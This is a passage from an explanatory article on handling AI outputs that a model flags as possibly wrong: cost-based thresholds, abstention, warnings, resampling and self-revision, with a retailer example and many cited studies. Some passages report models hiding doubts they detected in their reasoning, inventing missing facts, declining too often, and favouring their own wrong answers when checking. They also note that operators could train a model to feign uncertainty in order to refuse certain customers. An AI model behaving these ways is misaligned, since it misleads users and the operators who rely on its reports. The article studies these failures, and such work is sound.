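| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
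| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Even the best combination made the wrong choice about one time in eight. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, did much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked solutions showing how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly almost every time, including on the film task, which the training had left out.

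That success depended on the hint. Without it, the share of correct decisions fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as escalating. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. So the training taught it the easier part of the problem, which the retailer's software can do without any training by comparing a number with 92%. The software still lacks a reliable number to compare.

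Other research suggests keeping the threshold out of the prompt. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models went on answering almost every question as the stated penalty for errors rose, even when the best policy was to decline most of them. Models can also decline too often. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions although its instructed threshold was 10%. It also cites evidence that an instruction to abstain changes a model's behaviour more than the size of the penalty does.

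Training a model with penalties has more effect than describing them to it. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained models with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and a chosen penalty for a wrong answer. Different penalties produced models with different levels of caution, but a model trained for one penalty outperformed a model meant to adapt to any penalty. An operator whose costs changed might therefore have to train again. If the retailer kept a threshold in its own software instead, it would only have to change one number.

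### Setting the threshold on held-out data

An operator that doesn't trust a model's scores as probabilities can still use them to rank outputs and find a suitable threshold by experiment. It has people mark each output in a sample right or wrong, then checks what the error rate would have been at different thresholds. However, a threshold may look good on the sample by luck.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, deal with this by adding a safety margin. The operator first chooses the highest error rate it will accept among delivered outputs, and a list of candidate thresholds. For each candidate, it calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. The simpler of two versions is

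upper bound = observed error rate + √( ln(K/δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of sample outputs that the threshold would deliver, K is the number of candidates, and δ is the chance of failure that the operator tolerates. Of the thresholds whose bound is within the limit, the operator picks the one that delivers the most.

Suppose the retailer wants an error rate of at most 2% and tests ten thresholds, with δ set at 5%. One threshold would have delivered 4,000 of the sample outputs, 40 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 1%, but the formula puts the upper bound at 3.6%, so the threshold fails. The second version, the Clopper–Pearson bound, uses the exact distribution of the number of right and wrong answers. It puts the upper bound at about 1.5%, so the same threshold passes.

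Dividing δ by K matters because testing ten thresholds gives ten chances for one to pass by luck. The proof requires this division and a list of candidates fixed before anyone sees the results. The paper's pseudocode has neither, so an engineer who copied it would not get the full guarantee.

Sometimes no threshold passes. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested related methods on 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error limit, and the most successful certified only 80 of them. The usual reason was that the models made too many mistakes to begin with. If a system's overall error rate μ is above the limit α, it must withhold at least

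(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of its outputs, however good its scores are. This assumes that each output is simply right or wrong. To get from a 5% error rate to 1%, the retailer must hold back at least 4% of outputs, and that minimum assumes a flag that picks out only faulty ones. Its actual flag holds back 8.75% and still leaves an error rate of 1.1%.

The guarantee no longer holds when new requests differ from the sample. Dong and Shinnou assume that the requests and the sample come from the same distribution and that the model stays frozen. The retailer would break the first condition by starting to sell furniture and the second by accepting a model update from its supplier. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, with a 10% limit on the error rate. The error rate exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases. These were harsh tests, since the models' overall error rates on the new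 data were between 40% and 84%. A method that adjusted the threshold as results came in also failed in 14 cases.

A third method, which withheld any output it couldn't certify, never exceeded the limit. But it required feedback on whether each withheld output would have been right, and the retailer could get that only by paying someone to check. Even when such a guarantee holds, it applies only to the average delivered output, not to furniture questions in particular or to any one customer's answer.

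A limit on the average error rate can also conflict with the cost rule. With errors at $50 and reviews at $4, the retailer should review any output with more than an 8% chance of being wrong. Setting an 8% limit on selective risk would not enforce this, because selective risk is an average over all delivered outputs, while the cost rule applies to each output separately. Only 5% of the retailer's outputs are wrong, so it could deliver all of them without review and stay within the limit, but that would cost $25,000 a day instead of $8,500.

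### A test on IT support tickets

Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, tried the cost rule on 47,837 requests to an IT help desk. A classifier had to send each ticket to one of eight queues or pass it to a person. The study assigned a cost of 0 to choosing the right queue, 1 to passing the ticket to a person, and 5 to choosing a wrong queue, because someone would then have to find the mistake and redo the work. These costs were illustrative, and the study assumed that people always chose the right queue.

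By the formula, the classifier should act alone when it is at least 80% likely to be right. Gupta also tried five thresholds for this probability on a separate set of tickets, and 0.60 had the lowest cost. The table gives the results on new tickets for logistic regression, a conventional statistical classifier.

| Threshold | Tickets routed automatically | Of those, correct | Average cost per ticket |
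|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 84.7% | 0.763 |
| 0.50 | 81.0% | 92.1% | 0.510 |
| 0.60 | 70.5% | 95.0% | 0.472 |
| 0.70 | 60.1% | 96.8% | 0.494 |
| 0.80 | 48.7% | 98.2% | 0.556 |
| 0.90 | 33.7% | 99.4% | 0.673 |

The threshold of 0.60 cut the average cost by 38% and reduced wrong routes from 15.3% of all tickets to 3.5%. The cost rule was sound, but the formula's threshold did noticeably worse because the classifier was underconfident. A raw score of 0.80 didn't mean an 80% chance of being right. The table implies that tickets with scores between 0.60 and 0.70 went to the right queue about 85% of the time, so they were worth routing automatically under the 80% rule. Tickets with scores between 0.50 and 0.60 went to the right queue only about 73% of the time, so they were worth a person's attention.

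Four language models did much worse. Gupta prompted each with and without examples, and the best of the eight results was 47.7% accuracy. GPT-4o-mini, when given examples, reported 100% confidence on every ticket and was right on 45.9% of them. Recalibration changed every 100% to 48%, which was close to its actual accuracy but didn't help choose which tickets to route, because they all still had the same score. After recalibration, seven of the eight set-ups sent every ticket to a person, and the eighth routed 19 out of 1,000.

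Sending every ticket to a person was still the right decision, since it cost 1 unit a ticket and routing them all would have cost at least 2.6. The comparison is little evidence of what language models can do at their best, because the models tested were small or inexpensive and were given at most 24 examples and no definitions of the queues, while the conventional classifiers were trained on more than 33,000 labelled tickets.

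### When the cost is unknown or falls on someone else

One objection is that nobody knows what a wrong answer costs. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, acknowledge that the cost of rejecting a case is hard to set and depends heavily on context. They describe two alternatives, fixing the acceptable error rate and maximising coverage, or fixing the coverage and minimising errors. Both still imply a relative cost. A retailer that delivers every answer with at least a 75% chance of being right, and sends the rest to review, implicitly treats an error as four times as costly as a review.

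A rough estimate of what an error costs is often enough. With the retailer's flag, reviewing a flagged output is cheaper than delivering it unreviewed whenever an error costs more than $8.75. Reviewing unflagged outputs as well is worthwhile only when an error costs more than $365. Between those figures, the best policy is to review only the flagged outputs, so managers don't need to agree on whether an error costs $20 or $200.

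Gupta repeated the ticket analysis with 16 combinations of costs, and in 14 of them the selected policy beat both routing everything and sending everything to a person. But each policy was chosen using the correct costs, so this doesn't show what a bad estimate would do. The table above gives some idea. If a wrong route cost 10 units but the help desk had chosen its threshold believing the cost was 5, its cost per ticket would have been about 0.65, compared with 0.59 under the best policy. Getting the cost wrong by a factor of two would have added about 10%, whereas having no threshold would have brought the cost per ticket to 1.53.

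A single average is less useful when some mistakes are far worse than others. A wrong answer about a headphone's colour might cost the retailer $8, and one about a large refund $200, which would put their thresholds at 50% and 98%. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated such differences in *UtilityBench* by asking language models which question in a set of four would have the worst consequences if answered wrongly, and which the mildest. They used many such comparisons to calculate a severity for each of 15,000 questions. On a sample of 1,500, the ranking by severity agreed fairly well with one produced by 25 people (a correlation of 0.71).

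People may find it easier to say which of two mistakes is worse than to price either one. The retailer would still have to convert those comparisons into dollars, perhaps by pricing a few familiar cases. It also shouldn't expect the assistant to make these judgments as it answers. When Lei and colleagues told four models to consider the risk of each question before answering, the effect varied widely and was mostly no better than simply hinting that they could refuse.

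The other objection is that the formula minimises only the costs the operator enters, and an operator may leave out those that fall on its customers. The cost of abstention is especially easy to set too low, because the customer's wasted time doesn't appear in the retailer's accounts. Rabanser shows that an operator could also train a model to falsely report uncertainty about particular people, and so refuse them service while appearing cautious.

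Suppose that, of the $50 lost when the assistant gives a wrong answer, the retailer bears $8 and the customer $42. The customer might, for example, send the headphones back on day twenty, as the assistant said she could, and be refused a refund. If the retailer counted only its own losses, it would deliver flagged answers without review and save 34 cents on each. Its customers would lose an average of $19.20 on each. The retailer could choose to count the full $50, but it has little financial reason to. If it had to honour whatever its assistant told customers, it would bear the $42 as well, and reviewing flagged answers would be the cheapest option for the retailer too.

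## Abstention: withholding the flagged output

Sending flagged answers to a reviewer costs the retailer least, but no reviewers are available at night. The retailer must then either deliver a flagged answer, at an expected cost of $22.86, or withhold it, which costs $6.

A refusal on policy grounds can look like abstention to the customer. An assistant that declines to reveal another customer's address may have the correct address. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) separates such refusals, which concern policy, safety or copyright, from abstention, which concerns uncertainty. If the retailer counts refusals and abstentions together, it can't tell whether a rise in the total comes from a less certain model or a stricter rule.

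A partial answer includes only what the assistant is sure of, for example that the customer can return the headphones but should check the deadline. An answer with a visible warning also includes the possible fault, as in "thirty days, but I may be wrong". Kirichenko and colleagues count both as abstention. The retailer shouldn't count the answer with a warning, because a customer who ignores the warning will act on the deadline even if it is wrong.

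Models also decline by denying the premise of a question. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), premise denials made up 32.4% of responses to unanswerable questions when the models worked from memory, and 13.8% when they could search documents once. If a customer asks about returning a gift card and the assistant replies that the retailer doesn't sell gift cards, that claim may be false, so the software should treat the reply as an answer.

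### A threshold outside the model, or training inside it

An operator can set a threshold outside the model, or a developer can train the model to decline by rewarding "I don't know" more than a wrong answer. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* compares these methods on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions.

Comparing error rates alone would be misleading, since any model can make fewer errors by answering less. The researchers therefore set the threshold so that both methods answered the same share of questions, and broke the error rate down as follows:

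error rate among delivered answers = r₀/c − A − D × (1 − c)/c

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers every question, and c is coverage. A is the net share of delivered answers that training corrected. D is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong. For the retailer, r₀ is 5%, c is 91.25%, A is zero and D is 46%, which gives the earlier error rate of 1.1%. If training corrected 50 of the 100 missed faults, the error rate would halve even though the flag was no better.

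Much of the apparent gain from abstention training was of this kind. TruthRL, a method that trains with such rewards, had a D of 84%. A threshold on average log-probability had a D of only 59%, but a threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ, reached 85%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, which lowered its error rate by about 5 percentage points.

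The researchers then trained models for accuracy alone and added a threshold afterwards. With a probe as the confidence score, the average error rate was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, but the improvement came entirely from the one reasoning model, and the method did slightly worse on the other two. The stronger argument for the threshold is that it gives more control over coverage. Retraining TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining changed its coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings. Adding a threshold to a TruthRL model can only withhold more answers, because the software can't recover an answer the model never wrote.

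A newer training method does allow adjustment. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes giving a model a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and an intermediate value c for a safe fallback such as abstaining. The model should in principle attempt an answer when its chance of success is above c, but ordinary training sometimes produced models that always fell back. Training updates shrink as one outcome becomes nearly certain, so a model that almost always abstains gets very little push to try again.

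Arora and colleagues instead maximised

(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log(1 − P(error))

The logarithm of the success probability drops steeply as that probability approaches zero, so the model still has an incentive to solve the task. One model was trained at five levels of caution, each with its own instruction in the prompt. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% of problems to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. At that setting, the model therefore declined at least 73% of the problems, and at least a third of the answers it gave were wrong. It had only 4 billion parameters, so a stronger model might decline far less often.

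### Lost value

Every abstention policy withholds some answers that would have been right. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, calls this "lost value" and measures it for Chain-of-Self-Questioning, a method in which the model lists the facts it needs to answer a question and scores its confidence in each from 0 to 1. The model answers only if the average score reaches a threshold. Şenol tested eleven models on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions.

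| Method | Questions withheld | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Accuracy of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 0% | 13.1% | 86.9% |
| Self-questioning, threshold 0.50 | 5.4% | 10.9% | 88.5% |
| Self-questioning, threshold 0.80 | 6.2% | 10.5% | 88.8% |
| Self-questioning, threshold 0.90 | 12.3% | 8.9% | 89.7% |

At the highest threshold, 68.7% of the withheld questions were ones the same model had answered correctly with ordinary reasoning. An average model withheld about 100 questions, so it lost roughly 69 right answers to avoid 31 wrong ones. The trade-off was even worse for the last increase in the threshold, from 0.80 to 0.90, which withheld another 6.1% of questions but removed errors on only 1.6%, so about three in four of the extra abstentions prevented no error.

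The retailer's flag does somewhat better, since only 475 of its 875 flagged answers, or 54%, are sound. Even at Şenol's rate, abstaining would save the retailer money. Delivering an answer with a 31% chance of being wrong would cost $15.65 on average, compared with $6 for abstaining. At that rate, abstention would stop saving money if a wrong answer cost less than about $19.

The value lost through abstention also depends on how often the model is wrong to begin with. Şenol ran five of the models on 300 ordinary factual questions that they had to answer in their own words. Wrong answers fell from 41.2% of questions to 27.4%, while right answers fell only from 58.8% to about 56%. The method removed around four errors for each right answer it lost, whereas on TruthfulQA it lost two right answers for each error it removed.

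The TruthfulQA results may be a poor measure of differences between models, because the small Mistral 7B scored 89.1% when asked directly and GPT-5.5 scored 89.0%. The method also requires three model calls instead of one.

### Whether models decline the right questions

AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues built at Meta, tests whether models recognise questions that have no definite answer. It has more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets, including questions with false premises, questions about events after the model's training, and questions that leave out a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight when the user asks how much of a drug to give it. To create harder cases, the researchers deleted the information that came before the question in mathematics and science problems. Another model judged whether each response was an abstention, and its judgments matched human labels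 88% of the time.

Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training two models for reasoning made them abstain correctly 24% less often, on average. They often invented the missing information. Their reasoning expressed doubt more often than their final answers did, so in at least some failures they had detected the problem but didn't report it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models could internally recognize whether a problem was solvable but failed to abstain when it wasn't.

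An operator could treat doubt in the model's reasoning as a flag, but in the benchmark this also produced more false flags. A system prompt describing when to decline was a simpler remedy, and it raised correct abstentions without a significant increase in wrong ones.

That study used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and o1, but the problem persisted in newer ones, at least for robot planning. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested whether models would decline when they should, using 6,069 pairs of images and instructions. Abstention rates ranged from 9.2% to 39.0%, and GPT-5.4 abstained less when it reasoned more.

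More recent models vary widely in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research, always with an option to abstain. One version included the right answer among the choices, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. The table shows how often five of the models abstained.

| Model | Right answer offered | Right answer removed |
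|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 points on average across the eight models, and the increase was statistically clear for just two, Astra and Fable. Terra almost always chose an answer even when every answer was wrong. Astra abstained often, but 46% of its abstentions came when the right answer was available.

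Those abstentions weren't necessarily mistakes, because a model that doesn't know the answer should decline even if the answer is on the list. Wilcox and colleagues didn't make the models answer the questions they had declined, so the value lost by abstaining is unknown, and experts didn't check the questions. Still, a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model can tell when no good answer exists. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) attributes part of abstention to the prompt, so some of it may not reflect uncertainty.

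### Why models learn to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess because developers optimise them for tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points more on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

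If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and an abstention scores zero, a model should answer only when its probability of being right is above L / (1 + L). A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 3 gives 75%. The retailer's cost rule follows the same reasoning. With errors costing $50 and abstentions $6, the retailer should deliver an output only when its probability of being right is above 88%, which corresponds to a penalty of about 7.3. Benchmarks with no penalty for errors therefore favour models that guess far more than the retailer would want.

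*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple safeguard under different scoring rules. A model answered each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. For GPT-5, the safeguard lowered the average score from 0.49 to 0.42 when only accuracy counted, but raised it from 0.05 to 0.28 when a point was deducted for each error. The other three models showed the same reversal. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have rejected the safeguard, even though it removed many errors.

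The researchers propose stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can adjust its caution to the stakes. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better never to answer. The experiment shows which safeguards a scoring rule favours, but it doesn't show that changing public benchmarks would change how companies train their models. The Arctic results also suggest that companies have considerable freedom over how cautious their models are, since the most and least cautious of the eight models both came from OpenAI.

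### When withholding does harm

Şenol compares abstaining to a physician referring a difficult case to a specialist. The comparison fits when someone else can respond in time. But a customer might write at night that her headphones' charging case is hot and swelling, and ask whether she can leave it plugged in. If the assistant is 70% confident in its answer, it would withhold that answer under the retailer's usual rule.

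That rule assumes that withholding an answer costs little. Here, a wrong answer might cost $10,000 in expected harm, and withholding the answer might cost $8,000 because the customer may leave the case plugged in. The threshold would then fall to 1 − 8,000/10,000, or 20%. Delivering the doubtful answer would cost $3,000 on average, which is less than the cost of withholding it.

A better option than either is for the retailer to write a safety message in advance, telling the customer to unplug the case if she can do so safely, move away from it and call the emergency services if it smokes. The message doesn't depend on the assistant's answer, but the software must identify the subject of the question before it applies the ordinary threshold.

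Stopping can also do harm when an assistant is partway through a task. Suppose it is exchanging a pair of headphones and has cancelled the original order when it flags that it may have chosen the wrong replacement. If it stops there, the customer has no headphones on the way. The assistant needs a fallback that leaves her order in an acceptable state, such as restoring the original order or passing the exchange to an employee with a record of what it has done.

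Arora and colleagues trained a model to make this kind of choice in Minesweeper, where uncovering a mine ends the game. Avoiding every mine without finishing the board counted as a fallback. A model rewarded only for winning won 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17.0%. A model that also received a reward of 0.5 for the fallback won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. The model without the fallback reward made most of its errors late in the game, when a risky move might still win but a safe one earned nothing.

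The result suggests that rewarding an agent for stopping safely doesn't have to make it less successful. But unlike an unfinished exchange, an unfinished Minesweeper board does no damage, and the researchers didn't test coding agents or long tasks. The retailer would be safer if the assistant confirmed the replacement before cancelling anything.

### Unequal abstention across groups

An average abstention rate can hide large differences between groups of customers. Suppose that 2,000 of the retailer's 10,000 daily outputs go to customers who write in Spanish, and that 400 of the 875 flags are on those outputs. If the retailer withheld every flagged answer, these customers would get no answer 20% of the time, compared with about 6% for everyone else.

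A single threshold will often give different groups unequal coverage. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that groups receive equal coverage at every threshold only if the confidence score is statistically independent of the group. Otherwise, their coverage may happen to match at one threshold and then diverge when the operator changes it.

Unequal abstention rates can be fair. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predict how students will perform and found abstention rates of 19% to 22% for every gender category. The rates differed more by age, at 15% to 18% for younger students and 22% to 29% for older ones, which the paper attributes mainly to the harder mathematics that older students study. An operator can test such an explanation by comparing how many sound answers each group loses. If only 100 of the 400 flagged Spanish outputs were faulty, Spanish-language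 customers would lose 300 sound answers, or 15% of all their outputs, while the other customers would lose 175, or about 2%.

A group can also suffer because the model abstains too little. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) examines accuracy on the answers that remain after a model withholds its least confident ones. On a language task, withholding half of all answers raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group, but from 77% to 95% for the next worst. When models classified hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the models withheld more answers.

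The models made a disproportionate number of confident mistakes on these groups. A confidence threshold therefore withholds low-confidence answers, some of them right, and lets the confident mistakes through. One of the datasets shows how such mistakes can arise. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model that reads X-rays may learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid and miss untreated patients. Checking that the model abstains equally often on each group would not reveal this problem.

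Jones and colleagues had more success when they first trained models to be similarly accurate on every group. Withholding uncertain answers then improved accuracy for all groups, but the training required data that identified each example's group. Newer methods also need to be checked for differences between groups. *Dr. No* (2026) increases abstention by adjusting a model's internal signals. It does not test how this affects different languages and groups, and it recommends an audit before any high-stakes use.

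### Delivering the answer with a warning

A visible warning avoids some lost value because the customer still receives the answer. Whether it prevents harm depends on what she does next. The retailer could deliver "thirty days" with a note that the answer may be wrong and a link to the returns policy. Suppose that checking the policy costs a customer $2 of her time and always reveals the error. If a share h of customers check, the average cost of a flagged answer is

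h × $2 + (1 − h) × $22.86

The warning costs less than abstaining ($6) only if more than 81% of customers check, and less than a review ($4) only if more than 90% do. If half of them check, it costs $12.43. If there is no link, cautious customers have to contact the retailer, which costs $6, so the warning can never be cheaper than abstaining.

These figures make the customers' response the most important thing to measure. The retailer can count how many customers open the link before they act on a flagged answer, and compare how many errors still reach customers with and without the warning. Asking customers whether they noticed the warning would be less useful, since noticing it can prevent a loss only if they also check.

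## Resampling: discarding the output and trying again

Resampling is meant to get the customer a good answer, whereas abstention leaves her without one and a warning leaves her to find the error herself. In a fresh draw, the software discards the flagged answer and sends the model the original question again without showing it that answer. In a revision, the model sees its flagged answer and tries to improve it. The software can also pass the question to a stronger model, which usually costs more per answer.

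Resampling is of little use if the operator has set the model to always pick the most probable token, because the second output will usually match the first.

### The error rate after retrying until no flag appears

Suppose the software keeps sampling new answers until one is unflagged, then delivers it. Let p be the probability that a sampled answer is sound, m the share of faulty answers that are unflagged, and s the share of sound answers that are unflagged. Each sampled answer is faulty and unflagged with probability (1 − p)m, and sound and unflagged with probability ps. With the remaining probability, f, it is flagged and the software samples again.

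The loop delivers a faulty answer on attempt k if the first k − 1 draws carried flags and the next is faulty and unflagged, which has probability f^(k−1) × (1 − p)m. Adding this up over all attempts gives (1 − p)m / (1 − f). Since 1 − f is the chance that a draw carries no flag,

error rate = (1 − p)m / [(1 − p)m + ps]

The retailer's flag misses 20% of faulty answers and leaves 95% of sound ones unflagged. If a resampled answer has a 95% chance of being sound, 1.1% of the unflagged resamples will be faulty, the same rate as among answers that weren't flagged the first time. If the chance is only 30%, 33% of the unflagged resamples will be faulty.

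A weaker flag removes far fewer errors. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 75.5% of trivia questions correctly, then endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. With those figures, the formula gives an error rate of 18%, compared with 24.5% if the model always delivered its first answer.

Resampling would cost the retailer much less than review if the assistant were as accurate on flagged questions as it is on average, but flagged questions are not typical. That assumption gives an error rate of 1.1%, so about 10 of the 875 flagged questions would end in a wrong answer, at a cost of $479 a day. Reviewing them all costs $3,500.

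### Why flagged questions are the hard ones

The formula assumes that draws are independent and that p, m and s stay the same from one draw to the next. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) examined records of Llama 3 models attempting mathematics problems 10,000 times each. On two benchmarks, the correlation between two attempts at the same problem was between 0.4 and 0.6. This was because problems differ in difficulty, and a problem that a model fails once is probably one it usually fails. When Bay and Yearick compared five separate runs of a smaller model on the same problems, they found almost no correlation beyond what difficulty explained.

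So we can reasonably assume that repeated draws on one question are independent, provided that p is the model's accuracy on that question rather than its average over all questions.

Suppose that 500 of the retailer's 10,000 daily questions are hard, and that the assistant gets only 30% of them right. The total stays at 500 faults if it gets about 98.4% of the others right. Hard questions make up 5% of all requests but a third of the flagged ones. If the software resamples each of the 875 flagged questions until no flag appears, about 97 end in a wrong answer, 95 of them on hard questions. Those errors cost $4,834, or $5.52 per flagged question, a little less than abstaining ($6) but more than a review ($4).

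Even this may be too favourable, because it assumes the flag works as well on hard questions as on easy ones. Yax and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model is worst at detecting the mistakes it makes consistently. If the assistant missed half of its faults on hard questions instead of a fifth, 55% of the answers that eventually passed would be wrong.

### How retrying selects for faults the model can't see

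The same reasoning leads to a more general argument against retrying until the flag disappears:

1. Some faulty answers carry no flag.
2. The software delivers an answer only when it carries no flag.
3. A new draw doesn't make the flag any better at catching faults.
4. On a question that the model usually gets wrong, each new draw is therefore another chance to produce a fault that carries no flag.

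Every fault the loop delivers is therefore one that the flag missed, and extra attempts add more of them. The retailer's assistant delivers 100 missed faults on its first attempts, and unlimited retries would raise the total to 197.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made this argument early, about computer code, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They ran a much larger set of tests on solutions that had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests. In one task, a program had to pick out the positive numbers in a list. One model's solution also cut off everything after the decimal point, but it passed because the ordinary tests contained only whole numbers. Weaker models produced such false passes more often. Drawing more solutions doesn't make the tests more thorough, so the accuracy of the solutions that pass has a limit that no amount of computing can raise.

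Those tests came from outside the model. A self-flag may be a worse filter, because the same gap in a model's knowledge can both cause an error and keep the model from detecting it. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with questions about medical images. Six models judged the same wrong answers without being told which model had written each one. A model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had written that answer itself, even after the analysis adjusted for lenient judges and for errors that were hard for every model to spot.

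An operator might respond by making the model check each answer several times. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, shows mathematically why this helps less than it seems to. Errors that survive one check tend to be ones the checker is bad at catching, so the next check is less likely to catch them. In one of his examples, half of the answers are right to begin with, each check catches 70% of errors on average, and the results of two checks on the same error have a correlation of 0.3. Of the answers that pass five checks, 4.7% are wrong, compared with 0.24% if the checks were independent. If the checker can never catch some errors, repeating the check won't remove them.

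Han recommends changing the model family or the source of evidence instead of adding checks. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) simulated four checkers with independent blind spots, any of which could reject an answer. Together they cut the blind-spot rate from 76% to 40%, which is still high, and every question needed four checks. Confession training might also reduce missed faults, but only those the model can detect.

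Sampling many answers and delivering the most common one does not rely on the flag, but it has a similar limit. When the model's most likely answer is wrong, drawing more samples makes the system more likely to deliver it. Bay and Yearick examined 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 mathematics problems. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right on only 45%.

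Retrying still helps. In the retailer's case, it reduces the number of faulty answers among the flagged questions from 400 to 97. But an unflagged answer from a later attempt may be less trustworthy than one from the first. For the retailer, 1.1% of unflagged answers are wrong on the first attempt, 6.3% on the second, and 22% on the third.

### Revisions that see the flagged answer

Revision differs from resampling because the prompt includes the flagged answer. In a revision, the model might find and fix the mistake, but it might also repeat the mistake or replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

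Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, measured how often revision breaks right answers and fixes wrong ones in eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. Each model wrote its reasoning in separate steps and checked its own answer. If it judged the answer wrong, it looked for the first faulty step and resumed from the step before it. This process broke 10.9% of the right answers and fixed only 6.2% of the wrong ones. When the models checked each answer nine times and revised it only if all nine checks rejected it, they broke 6.0% and fixed 3.5%.

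The balance would be worse for a service that is usually right, because it has many more sound answers for careless revision to break than faulty ones to fix. At the rates for a single check, the retailer's assistant would break about 1,036 of its 9,500 sound answers and fix 31 of its 500 faulty ones. The actual damage would be smaller, because the assistant's hypothetical flag is far more selective than the checks in that experiment, which wrongly rejected about a third of right answers.

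Revision fixed 6.4% of wrong answers and broke 2.5% of right ones when the model eventually accepted an answer, but it broke 77.4% of initially right answers when the model reached the limit on attempts without accepting one. Samanta and colleagues therefore restored the first answer in those cases, and revision then did more good than harm overall. An operator who limits the number of attempts should likewise avoid delivering the last one just because it came last.

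A flag can also predict whether a model will change its answer without predicting whether the new answer will be right. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Gemma saw its answer, judged it, and then answered again. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had endorsed. But when it changed a wrong answer, the new one was right only about a third of the time, whether it had rejected or endorsed the original. Its stated confidence barely predicted which changes would succeed. A probe of the model's internal activity did somewhat better, but not well enough to decide individual cases. Answering again raised overall accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%.

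Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found a similar separation between detecting and correcting errors in three older models solving arithmetic word problems. GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors and corrected 27%, while Claude 3 Haiku detected 10% and corrected 29%. Allowing up to three rounds raised the share corrected to 68% for GPT-3.5 and 61% for Claude 3 Haiku. But the experiment retried only answers already known to be wrong, so it couldn't measure how often the same procedure would make right answers wrong.

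Small models gained little from trying again, even with hints based on the correct answers, which a deployed assistant wouldn't have. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, showed models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters their wrong answers alongside the right ones and had them write themselves hints that didn't reveal the solution. When the models retried the questions with these hints, average accuracy rose by only 4.4 percentage points, and longer hints went with smaller gains.

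Revision helped in other experiments. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) reports a case where it raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning from 74.0% to 78.3% on questions about inferring causes from correlations. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found improvements over ordinary prompting on several kinds of task, most consistently where the model could easily verify the result. But an operator still needs to count both the right answers that revision makes wrong and the wrong answers it corrects.

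### Retries with a real check or new information

The argument against retrying applies only if the check can miss faults. A proof checker is designed not to. The one in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, accepts a proof only if every step follows. If m is zero, the formula gives an error rate of zero even when the model rarely succeeds, so extra attempts take computing time but don't lead to false proofs being accepted.

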